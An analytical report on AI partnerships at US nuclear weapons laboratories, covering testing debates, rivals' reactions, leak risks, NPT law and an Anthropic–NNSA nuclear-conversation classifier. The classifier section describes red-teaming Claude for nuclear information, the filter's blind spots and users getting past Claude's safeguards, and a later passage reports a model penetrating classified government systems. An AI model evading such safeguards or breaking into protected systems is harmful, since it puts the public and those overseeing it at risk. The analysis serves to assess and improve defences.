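On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the process would begin immediately, according to Axios' *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says* (2025). Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, but there were no public reports of full nuclear tests by Russia or China. Fortune (2025) reported that the Kremlin denied testing warheads and warned that it would test them if the United States did.

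Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly interpreted the order more narrowly. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*, reported that Wright spoke of "noncritical explosions" and said he did not think the country would resume explosive nuclear tests. But after a report that energy officials planned to talk the president out of an explosive test, a White House official said that "nothing has been eliminated from consideration", according to a news story posted by the University of Arizona. The Energy Department denied trying to dissuade the president.

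On February 6, 2026, the State Department's Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had conducted explosive nuclear tests and had prepared for some with yields in the hundreds of tons. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. The accusation centers on a June 2020 event at Lop Nur, China's former test site. Kimball says data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents China's moratorium as 30 years of restraint.

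These accusations are hard to settle from a distance. A country can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but it isn't in force. The United States made a similar charge against Russia in 2019. When asked whether Russia was conducting such tests, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency would say only that it had "the capability", according to the Arms Control Association. Russia denied the charge and raised its own concerns about American activities. If AI lets NNSA run more subcritical experiments in Nevada, other governments will see more activity there that they could mistake for explosive tests.

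In the May 2026 hearing, Wright declined to promise that there would be no explosive test, saying the decision belonged to the commander in chief. In September, Russia's foreign ministry was still calling Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026), a state media report. But Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the US and China had been holding quiet talks about China's arsenal and its compliance with the ban. By October, the administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Such visits could help settle some suspicions about compliance without AI or an explosive test.

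On September 30, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada using only chemical explosives. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast imitated the kind of muffled explosion that China's accusers suspect it of conducting. When Kimball spoke on October 9, the United States had threatened to conduct a nuclear test but had not done so.

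### Whether AI figured in the debate

None of the officials who argued for or against testing appears to have cited AI. Trump pointed to what other countries were doing, and neither he nor DiNanno claimed that American warheads had become unreliable or that a new design needed testing. Better simulation would not have addressed either official's argument, because a president can order a test to match a rival even if his physicists don't need one.

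Opponents of new tests came closest to addressing this question when they discussed computing. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told Good Morning America that the laboratories' computing power gives the United States an edge, and that new tests could let Russia and China catch up. Reed made much the same point about the modeling codes developed from more than a thousand American tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists broadly agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own tests and learn from them.

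AI could strengthen this argument, although Davenport and Reed did not mention it. The more the laboratories can extract from old records, the more valuable the American archive becomes and the less they would learn from another test. China has data from only 45 tests, so its designers, and any AI models they train, could learn much more from each new one. BISI's *From Ground Zero to Zeroes and Ones*, a think tank report that favors simulation over renewed testing, discusses AI mainly as a source of cyber risk to the systems that command nuclear forces.

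## Do rival states read the partnerships as escalation?

No Chinese or Russian official appears to have publicly called the AI partnerships at the American weapons laboratories an escalation. China has criticized American nuclear policy and warned about military AI in general, while Russia has focused on arms treaties and nuclear testing. Either government could be more worried in private, since neither can see what Los Alamos does with OpenAI's model. But NNSA's public promises of new weapons give them more reason to worry than the partnerships do.

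### Why a rival might assume the worst

The argument that the partnerships will alarm rivals rests on the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make others feel less safe. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the example of Britain in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, so other countries had reason to fear it even if Britain only wanted to defend itself.

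Jervis thought the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell each other's offensive forces from defensive ones. He combined these into four possible worlds:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can't tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Very dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may strike first | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often find policies that suit them all |
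| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states get some warning of it | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

Nuclear weapons make the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons harder to apply. Neither side can protect its cities, so each relies on being able to retaliate. Anything that threatens the other side's ability to retaliate therefore counts as offensive, even missile defenses for cities. Jervis considered highly accurate warheads mostly offensive for this reason. Stronger missile silos and warning systems are defensive because they don't make a first strike easier.

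By this standard, studying how plutonium ages is not very threatening, because it preserves what the American arsenal can already do, but designing a new warhead for hard and deeply buried targets is more threatening, because those targets might include a rival's command bunkers. An AI model at Los Alamos can help with both, and a Chinese analyst can't tell from what OpenAI has published about its agreement which kind of work the model is doing.

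Small batches of special-purpose weapons, which NNSA might make to fill "deterrence gaps", could also alarm rival states. In the 1970s Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to be able to strike selected targets without launching an all-out attack. Jervis agreed with him that this wouldn't give the United States a first-strike capability, but thought it would still make the Soviet Union less secure, because no one could promise that a later American government wouldn't use it to change the status quo.

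Research is especially hard to interpret from outside. Jervis pointed out that even a country with no wish to threaten its rival's missile submarines has a reason to research hunting submarines, because otherwise it wouldn't know how easily the rival could find its own. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, similarly argues that the United States must push its own use of AI to avoid being surprised. This is a good argument, and the director of a Chinese weapons laboratory could make it too. Each country could then be exploring AI out of caution while the other took it for preparation.

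AI adds uncertainty about how quickly a weapon can be developed. Jervis took some comfort in knowing that offensive weapons almost always take a fair amount of time to build, which gives other countries time to respond. If Chinese officials believe that NNSA can develop a weapon in half or a third of the usual time, they may decide they can't wait for clear evidence. The slow production of plutonium pits should reassure them somewhat, since they can watch the unfinished plant in South Carolina by satellite. They would get less warning if NNSA used old pits to deliver a weapon in four years.

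How long a rival can wait before responding depends on how vulnerable it is. Jervis argued that a state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, believing that the United States would still be safe if the Soviets got ahead for a while. Russia has roughly as many warheads as the United States, so it can probably wait to see what AI does for American designers. China has far fewer warheads and a smaller margin for error, though its buildup is increasing that margin.

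Rival states have a lot of published material to read. The Department of Energy's list of Genesis challenges includes one on linking warhead design to production. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists "strategic deterrence" and "stockpile modernization" among the things its researchers use AI to advance. NNSA's announcement about Venado is less informative. It quotes an Nvidia executive who called the computer "a time machine for science, and now, a forge for intelligence", but the quote contains no information about warheads.

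### What China and Russia have said

Rivals could react by protesting, starting a similar AI program, or changing their nuclear forces. Protesting takes the least effort and is the easiest to check.

The most detailed recent statement of China's position is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China released it on November 27, 2025, three days after President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, but it was almost certainly not a response. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that it was the first since 2005. Chinese experts had expected it for more than a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). Three days was too short to add a considered objection to Genesis, but officials had known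 about OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos for ten months, and NNSA had announced in August that the model was running.

In the white paper, China accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war. China plainly means the United States, since it also blames this country for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. China also warns that military uses of AI, cyberspace and outer space are changing the balance between offense and defense. Its policy on military AI covers the need for human control and weapons such as drone swarms. Neither this policy nor China's nuclear policy mentions OpenAI, Genesis or the use of AI to design warheads.

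China does single out American programs. It calls on the United States to stop developing the Golden Dome missile defense system and deploying intermediate-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific region. This fits Jervis's theory well, because a missile shield could weaken China's ability to retaliate, while a language model at Los Alamos might at most help someone design a weapon that could do so years from now.

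Russia has made similar protests. In 2026 Russian officials objected to Trump's order on nuclear testing, to France's plan to enlarge its arsenal, and to what they described as Washington's failure to engage with their ideas for replacing New START. None of these complaints was about AI in the weapons laboratories.

Some Chinese commentary on AI is more confident than fearful. Asia Times reported that before President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American restrictions on technology but thought these would push Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient. They were predicting a reaction to American export controls, not to the use of AI on warheads.

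Rival governments may be worried about the partnerships without saying so publicly. They keep most of their intelligence assessments secret, and China may not want to condemn something its own weapons scientists would like to do. Still, China has publicly objected to many American nuclear programs, so its silence on the partnerships is at least weak evidence that it considers them less important than missile defense.

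### AI in other countries' weapons programs

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted advanced computing well before OpenAI's partnership with Los Alamos. A Wall Street Journal review of procurement documents, summarized in DatacenterDynamics' *China’s nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*, found that the academy had obtained chips made by companies such as Intel and Nvidia at least a dozen times since 2020. It got them through resellers in China, although the United States had put it on an export blacklist in 1997. At least 34 of its research papers over a decade mentioned using American chips, and nuclear experts linked at least seven of those to maintaining the stockpile.

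The academy bought the chips before the partnerships existed, so the purchases can't have been a reaction to them. They could be part of a much slower reaction to American laboratories, which began replacing nuclear tests with supercomputers in the 1990s. China had good reason to do the same when it stopped testing. The academy could also use the chips for ordinary physics simulations, and the documents don't show whether its scientists use a commercial language model.

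Evidence of AI models is clearer elsewhere in the Chinese military. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes procurement documents that show the military adopting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Chinese military experts want to build them into the whole chain from sensors and intelligence to commanders. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes similar interest in Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download.

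The timing is weak evidence that China was matching the United States, even though the DeepSeek documents came to light in the same year that o3 arrived at Los Alamos. DeepSeek released the model that made it famous in January 2025, so the Chinese military had an obvious reason to start buying that year whatever OpenAI did. The planned uses also differ, since they concern command, surveillance and intelligence. A Chinese officer who wanted help with those would probably watch the Pentagon more closely than the weapons laboratories.

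China's own explanation for modernizing its forces is consistent with imitation. In the white paper, it promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and it says that it is modernizing in line with "global military revolution trends". A government that follows global trends will tend to adopt what the American military adopts, even if it feels no more threatened than before. Such imitation could bring AI into Chinese warhead design without a security dilemma, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether China was copying the United States or responding to a perceived threat.

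The United States faces the same problem in interpreting another Chinese project. In April 2025, scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which is separate from the weapons academy, published a paper on an AI system that distinguishes real nuclear warheads from decoys. The system builds on a method that Chinese and American scientists jointly proposed more than a decade earlier. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), one of the main difficulties was training and testing the AI with sensitive nuclear data, including the specifications of real warheads.

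An arms control specialist would welcome this work, because inspectors need some way to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. A suspicious American official could point out that Chinese scientists now have experience training AI on warhead data. Both could be right, and the paper alone wouldn't show whether China also uses such data to design weapons.

Much less is public about Russia, Britain and France. Russia's nuclear center at Sarov has had a powerful supercomputer for years. It became widely known in 2018, when the authorities arrested engineers for trying to mine bitcoin on it. Britain and France also maintain their warheads with simulations instead of nuclear tests. None of this shows whether weapons designers in the three countries use frontier models. Britain and France are American allies, so even if their designers did use them, that would be poor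 evidence of how a rival reacts.

### Have nuclear forces changed?

A change in nuclear forces would matter most, and there is no good evidence that the partnerships have caused one. Researchers found hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in 2021, four years before OpenAI's agreement, and China must have planned them even earlier. China's white paper says the country keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and is improving its early warning, command and control, rapid response and ability to get missiles past defenses. The Arms Control Association found that the paper gives only a limited explanation for the size of the buildup.

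The record so far therefore suggests independent plans, or plans that respond to older American programs, but it doesn't rule out a later reaction. If Chinese officials decided in late 2025 that AI had made American warhead design more dangerous, it might take them until the 2030s to build anything in response. They might also respond in ways that satellite images wouldn't show, such as giving their own designers more money.

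China promises never to enter a nuclear arms race with any country in "level of expenditure, quantity, or scale". The promise does not cover quality, where AI would be most useful to a warhead designer. China could therefore keep it and still compete with Los Alamos to design better warheads.

### How much should a partnership change a rival's mind?

Officials and companies reply that the partnerships are routine, since the laboratories have always bought industry's best computers. This should reassure a rival less if governments are much more likely to form such partnerships when they want new warheads than when they don't.

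Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the United States has begun a drive for new warhead capabilities. The analyst also thinks that a country with such a drive would be 90 percent likely to install a frontier model at a weapons laboratory, and that a country without one would be 60 percent likely to do so. Now imagine 100 countries in this position:

1. 30 have a drive for new warheads, and 27 of them (90 percent) install a model.
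2. 70 have no such drive, and 42 of them (60 percent) install one anyway.
3. So 69 countries install a model, and 27 of the 69, about 39 percent, have the drive.

News of the partnership should therefore raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to 39 percent. Revising a belief in light of evidence this way is called Bayesian updating. If countries with and without the drive were equally likely to form a partnership, 30 percent of the countries with a model would have the drive, and the analyst's estimate would not change.

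Jervis made the same point without numbers, observing that states pay special attention to actions they think a peaceful state wouldn't take. A railway near a border is more alarming if it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. AI models have obvious uses everywhere, so by this reasoning adopting one should alarm rivals less.

The history supports the claim that such partnerships are routine. The Department of Energy's *AI National Defense Strategy* (2024), dated ten months before OpenAI announced its agreement, set out plans to apply AI to nuclear security by working with the people who design, produce and analyze weapons. Livermore had been using machine learning in its weapons work since at least 2019. If the chance that a partnership would form without a new warhead drive is 85 percent instead of 60, the analyst's estimate of the probability of such a drive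 rises only from 30 to 31 percent.

But the analyst could object that the 2024 document shows weapons designers were the intended users from the start. A routine practice can still help design new warheads. The officials' reply is good evidence that the partnerships don't reveal a change in American intentions, but it doesn't show that those intentions were harmless to begin with.

Officials' statements are much stronger evidence of a U.S. drive for new capabilities than the partnership is. Suppose a speech promising new weapons is 80 percent likely if the drive exists and 10 percent likely if it doesn't. Hearing the speech alone would raise the estimated probability of a drive from 30 to 77 percent. Hearing it after learning of the partnership would raise it from 39 to 84 percent, assuming that neither the speech nor the partnership directly makes the other more likely.

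A real Chinese analyst hardly needs to estimate this probability, because NNSA administrator Brandon Williams has said he wants two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. The analyst might learn from the partnership how quickly the United States could deliver them, though public schedules don't yet show any warhead arriving earlier because of AI.

Even a small update could matter if the analyst's government was close to a decision. If ignoring a real American drive would do it twice as much harm as responding to an imaginary one, it should respond once it thinks the chance of a drive is above one in three. An update from 30 to 39 percent would therefore change its decision. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, and a government that feared it more would respond at an even lower probability.

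By the same numbers, restraint could be reassuring. In the example, only 3 of the 31 countries that don't install a model have a drive for new warheads, so an analyst who was sure that Los Alamos had refused a model should lower the estimated chance of such a drive to about 10 percent. But a laboratory can run a downloaded model on a classified machine without telling anyone, so an American announcement that it had refused would reassure the analyst much less than proof would. This weakens the case for expecting restraint by suppliers to calm rivals, unless the government also lets someone check.

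### Declarations and talks

The simplest remedy would be for the United States to declare what its laboratories use AI for. A claim that they use it only to maintain existing warheads would be false, because Los Alamos is designing the W93 and Williams wants AI to improve warhead designs. The United States could truthfully say that AI helps with both old and new warheads, which would be more open but probably less reassuring.

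Declarations are also weak evidence, because a government with aggressive plans could make them just as easily. China says in the white paper that transparency about intentions and policies is of the "most practical significance", and calls its promise never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical transparency measure. American officials who doubt that promise would presumably want to know more about China's weapons. Chinese officials have as much reason to doubt an American statement about what happens on Venado. Publishing a list of the warhead programs that use commercial AI would be more informative, because rivals could compare the list with budgets and later deployments.

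The existing agreements between Washington and Beijing on AI don't cover warhead research. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). National security adviser Jake Sullivan said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

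The two leaders also agreed in Lima on the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The commitment is broad enough to include warhead research, but they didn't define the phrase or say how either side would check compliance, so a laboratory director could call almost any project prudent.

States have found it harder to agree on military uses of AI other than the decision to launch nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish arms control institute, the United States promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, as well as declarations from a series of international summits, but China and India stayed out of them. If China won't make general promises about military AI, it seems unlikely to accept detailed rules for its weapons academy.

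In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that its next meeting would be held by November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", though it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also says the dialogue will cover risks and benefits. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons or warhead research.

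China seems to value the dialogue. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported a favorable official response two days later. The dialogue could in principle take up warhead research, which is surely an AI-related risk. The incident channel is less suitable because a hotline is useful when an AI system does something dangerous and unexpected, while a physicist comparing warhead designs is doing deliberate work over several years.

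Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional operations, but it still covers only the use of weapons. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent also said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their lead, and that same week the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

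The phrase "strategic stability" can make these talks sound closer to arms control than they are. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* explains that China uses the phrase as much for politics and economics as for the military balance.

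The administration's proposal for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites might do more, though it is meant to settle suspicions about testing. Regular contact would let scientists ask what a new computer was for and judge whether the answer made sense, even though visitors couldn't inspect a classified model or watch a warhead simulation.

Talks between Washington and Beijing also leave out Russia. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT already have a joint forum, which China coordinated until August 2025. The forum has produced two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. The five states could also use it to agree on what counts as a new warhead, which American officials and their domestic critics still dispute.

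## Do the partnerships help nuclear weapons spread?

Most of the objections so far concern countries that already have nuclear weapons. Two others concern horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states or groups. One is that warhead secrets could leak through an AI model or a company's staff. The other is that American companies set a bad example by supplying a weapons laboratory while refusing weapons help to everyone else. A leak from OpenAI's model on Venado is less likely than some critics suggest, but the risk will grow if Los Alamos trains models on its own weapons data. The effect of the example is harder to judge because another government might not use it for decades.

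### How warhead secrets could leak

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is worried about giving AI companies access to nuclear data. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) mainly criticizes governments for weakening nuclear safety rules to speed up power plants for AI data centers, but it also argues that OpenAI's work with the national laboratories would require them to give the company nuclear secrets, either as training data or in the questions that staff type. A model trained on sensitive data retains some of it, and an attacker may be able to recover it from the model's answers alone. The institute adds that AI companies lack the expertise to recognize a nuclear secret, and that regulators haven't adapted export controls to AI models.

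Training a model changes its weights, so what it learned goes wherever the weights go, but asking it a question leaves them unchanged. Los Alamos runs its own copy of o3 on Venado, an air-gapped machine, so a physicist's question about a warhead shouldn't reach OpenAI or affect the version of o3 that the public used. The claim that OpenAI would have to receive the secrets therefore looks wrong for Venado.

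It fits Livermore better, because questions that staff put to Claude presumably went to computers outside the laboratory. Staff are not allowed to type classified information into it, but people make mistakes, and several harmless details can add up to something sensitive. Laboratories already have to manage this risk when staff use email and search engines. A chatbot increases it somewhat because people get better answers when they explain their problem in detail.

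Los Alamos also wants to train frontier-class models on its weapons testing data. Such a model could contain the kind of knowledge that worries the AI Now Institute. The laboratory would surely keep it on a classified network, but the model would condense material now spread across many archives, some of it on tapes in a locked room, into one file that would be easier to steal. Los Alamos would also have to keep the model from revealing information to employees who aren't cleared to read the records it came from.

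Classified networks aren't perfectly secure either. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported on a test that Anthropic ran with American intelligence agencies. The company's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, though the official who described the test said it hadn't necessarily exploited them that fast. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The test is a good reason not to assume that a model is safe just because it is on a classified machine, though it doesn't show that anyone could break into Venado, whose air gap makes an attack from outside much harder.

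People can also leak secrets. OpenAI promised that researchers with security clearances would advise the laboratories, and Livermore's director, Kim Budil, wants staff to move back and forth between the laboratories and the companies. The risk of leaks predates AI. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Contractors' employees have held clearances ever since, so a few more at OpenAI don't create a new kind of danger, but they do work for companies that foreign spies already have strong reasons to target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that close collaboration between the companies and the laboratories makes intellectual property theft more damaging.

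Even a serious leak wouldn't give anyone a bomb, because a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The NPT's inspections cover nuclear material rather than knowledge. Under Article III in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, non-nuclear states accept safeguards that let inspectors check that none of this material goes to weapons. Leaked American designs would therefore probably be more useful to North Korea, which has the material and has already tested bombs, than to a group starting from nothing.

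### What Article I prohibits

Article I of the NPT forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids them to help any non-nuclear state make or acquire the weapons. Article II forbids non-nuclear states to accept a transfer, make the weapons or seek help in making them.

An American company that supplies Los Alamos does none of these things. It is giving software, not weapons, to its own government, and the United States is already a nuclear-weapon state. A leak would be less clear-cut, since Article I forbids assistance "in any way". But a promise not to assist others doesn't usually include a promise to prevent every theft, so a theft would probably count as bad security rather than a breach. A government that knowingly gave a non-nuclear ally a model containing warhead data would have a much weaker defense.

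Sharing such a model with Britain would be a harder case. The ban on assistance wouldn't apply, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, but the ban on transfers covers every recipient. The two countries have exchanged nuclear material under a 1958 agreement. British Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon told Parliament that these exchanges don't contravene the NPT because they don't involve weapons or devices (Hansard, 2001). By that reasoning, the United States could also let British designers use a model trained on American test data.

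The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks how countries' conduct compares with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), takes a much stricter view in *The prohibition on transfer*. It believes the United States violates Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by exporting key components of Britain's arsenal. The TPNW's ban on transfers uses almost the same words as Article I. The monitor interprets the TPNW's ban to cover technical information detailed enough for another state to develop a warhead, if the supplier knows the state will use it that way. An AI model that could provide such information might also be covered.

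Lawyers haven't settled what "transfer" means even for physical bombs. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and says this isn't a transfer because it retains control of them in peacetime. Many other NPT members disagree. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, finds that neither the treaty's wording, nor its drafting history, nor what states have done since resolves the question. The drafters had bombs in mind, so the question would be even harder to settle for an AI model.

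### The nuclear classifier

Someone who wanted help with a nuclear weapon would find it much easier to ask a public chatbot than to break into Los Alamos. Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier to catch people who try this. It works somewhat like a spam filter, sorting conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and potentially dangerous ones. They developed it as follows:

1. From April 2024, NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous information out of Claude. Axios reported that they tested at least two versions and that Anthropic did not disclose what they found.
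2. After a year, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
4. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate test prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. There were more than 300, none taken from real users, to protect their privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
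5. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process.

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gave its accuracy in testing as 96 percent. Anthropic reported that the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones, and raised no false alarms.

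These are good results, but the harmless part of the test was small. Anthropic didn't give its size, but the published rates allow an estimate. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts, since there were no false alarms. The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the dangerous prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 percent of the whole test. Dangerous prompts must therefore have made up about 73 percent of the test:

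3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. Classifying all 80 correctly is still consistent with an actual false alarm rate of almost 4 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

When nearly all conversations are harmless, even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and that 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 95 dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, so Anthropic would need another way to sort the flagged conversations.

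When news from the Middle East got more people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations as a group, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic's favorable account of how the classifier performs on real conversations doesn't include a detection rate, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

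The 94.8 percent figure could also be too high. Anthropic based both the classifier and the test on NNSA guidance, and a person with something to hide might write differently. In a more realistic trial, the classifier caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But they were using deliberately worrying prompts and weren't trying to get past this safeguard. The classifier also monitored only part of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it. If that part had been half, the classifier would have caught at most about 47 percent of dangerous conversations.

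Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

But a model might not need secrets to be dangerous, because chatbots are very good at summarizing public facts. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. Nobody built the weapon, so we don't know whether it would have worked, but the government evidently thought a good summary of public facts could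 be worth keeping secret.

Khlaaf also co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, which argues that attackers can always find a way around a model's safeguards. Her two objections are compatible, because a model can reveal few nuclear secrets if it was never given any, but safeguards can't reliably stop it from revealing those it was given. If she is right, the most important precaution is to keep weapons data out of any model that the public can use. Los Alamos's air gap does that better than Anthropic's classifier could.

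An imperfect filter can still be useful, since it may stop careless or less skilled people and alert Anthropic to others. But more recent evidence supports some of Khlaaf's pessimism. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick 2026) covers a September report in which Anthropic described how hostile users were misusing Claude despite its safeguards. Anthropic didn't design the nuclear classifier to catch people working on missiles, but users who can get past one safeguard may be able to get past another.

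The classifier also protects only the models that run behind it. Other developers can copy Anthropic's approach, but a person who downloads a model can run it without any classifier. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the Forum will publish material on nuclear threats only after expert review, because publications could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to compare companies' safeguards.

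### Is it a double standard?

Anthropic lists both the classifier and Claude's introduction at Livermore as past projects with the Energy Department. Its usage policy forbids customers from using its models to design weapons but allows exceptions for some government customers. A critic could say that the company treats nuclear weapons work as too dangerous for anyone except its own government.

Different rules for different customers aren't necessarily hypocritical. A pharmacist supplies morphine to a hospital but refuses it to a stranger. The NPT also sets different rules for nuclear-weapon states, which it defines as those that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Governments rely on this distinction. The UK government, for example, has noted in a fact sheet that Britain is "recognised as a nuclear weapon State" under the treaty. A company that helps Los Alamos but would refuse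 a similar laboratory in Brazil could say it is only following the NPT.

Critics reply that the difference was supposed to be temporary. The Marshall Islands' application to the International Court of Justice (2014) describes the NPT as a bargain in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and the nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate the weapons' elimination. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a weapon by 1967, but this definition doesn't give them a permanent right to keep their weapons. The preamble names "the liquidation of all their existing stockpiles" as a goal.

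In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which left the five states' special status without an end date but kept the disarmament duty in force. The critics are right about the bargain, but that doesn't mean a company must not supply a nuclear-weapon state in the meantime, because the special status lasts until it is negotiated away. Their argument is strongest against work on new warheads. Unlike helping to track smuggled uranium, helping to design a weapon meant to serve for decades helps prolong an arrangement that was supposed to end.

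### Will other governments follow the example?

The clearest sign that the partnerships had weakened a norm would be a government citing them to justify something that would otherwise be harder to defend. Russia cited U.S. nuclear sharing in this way in 2023, when President Putin announced that Russia would place nuclear weapons in Belarus. He pointed out that the United States had kept such weapons in allied countries for decades and trained their pilots to use them. "We agreed that we will do the same," he said, according to Hood.

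Putin may have wanted to put weapons in Belarus anyway and used NATO only as an excuse. Even so, a good excuse makes it awkward for the United States to object. The United States began sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies in 1954, almost 70 years before Putin cited the practice. OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos dates only from January 2025, so even if nobody has cited it yet, that is weak evidence that nobody will.

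It is unclear whether any non-nuclear state has cited the partnerships to defend its own plans. At the 2026 NPT conference, governments that discussed AI were mostly concerned with command and control. It is also unclear whether another nuclear-armed state has made a similar deal with an AI company, since the secrecy of foreign weapons programs makes such deals hard to detect.

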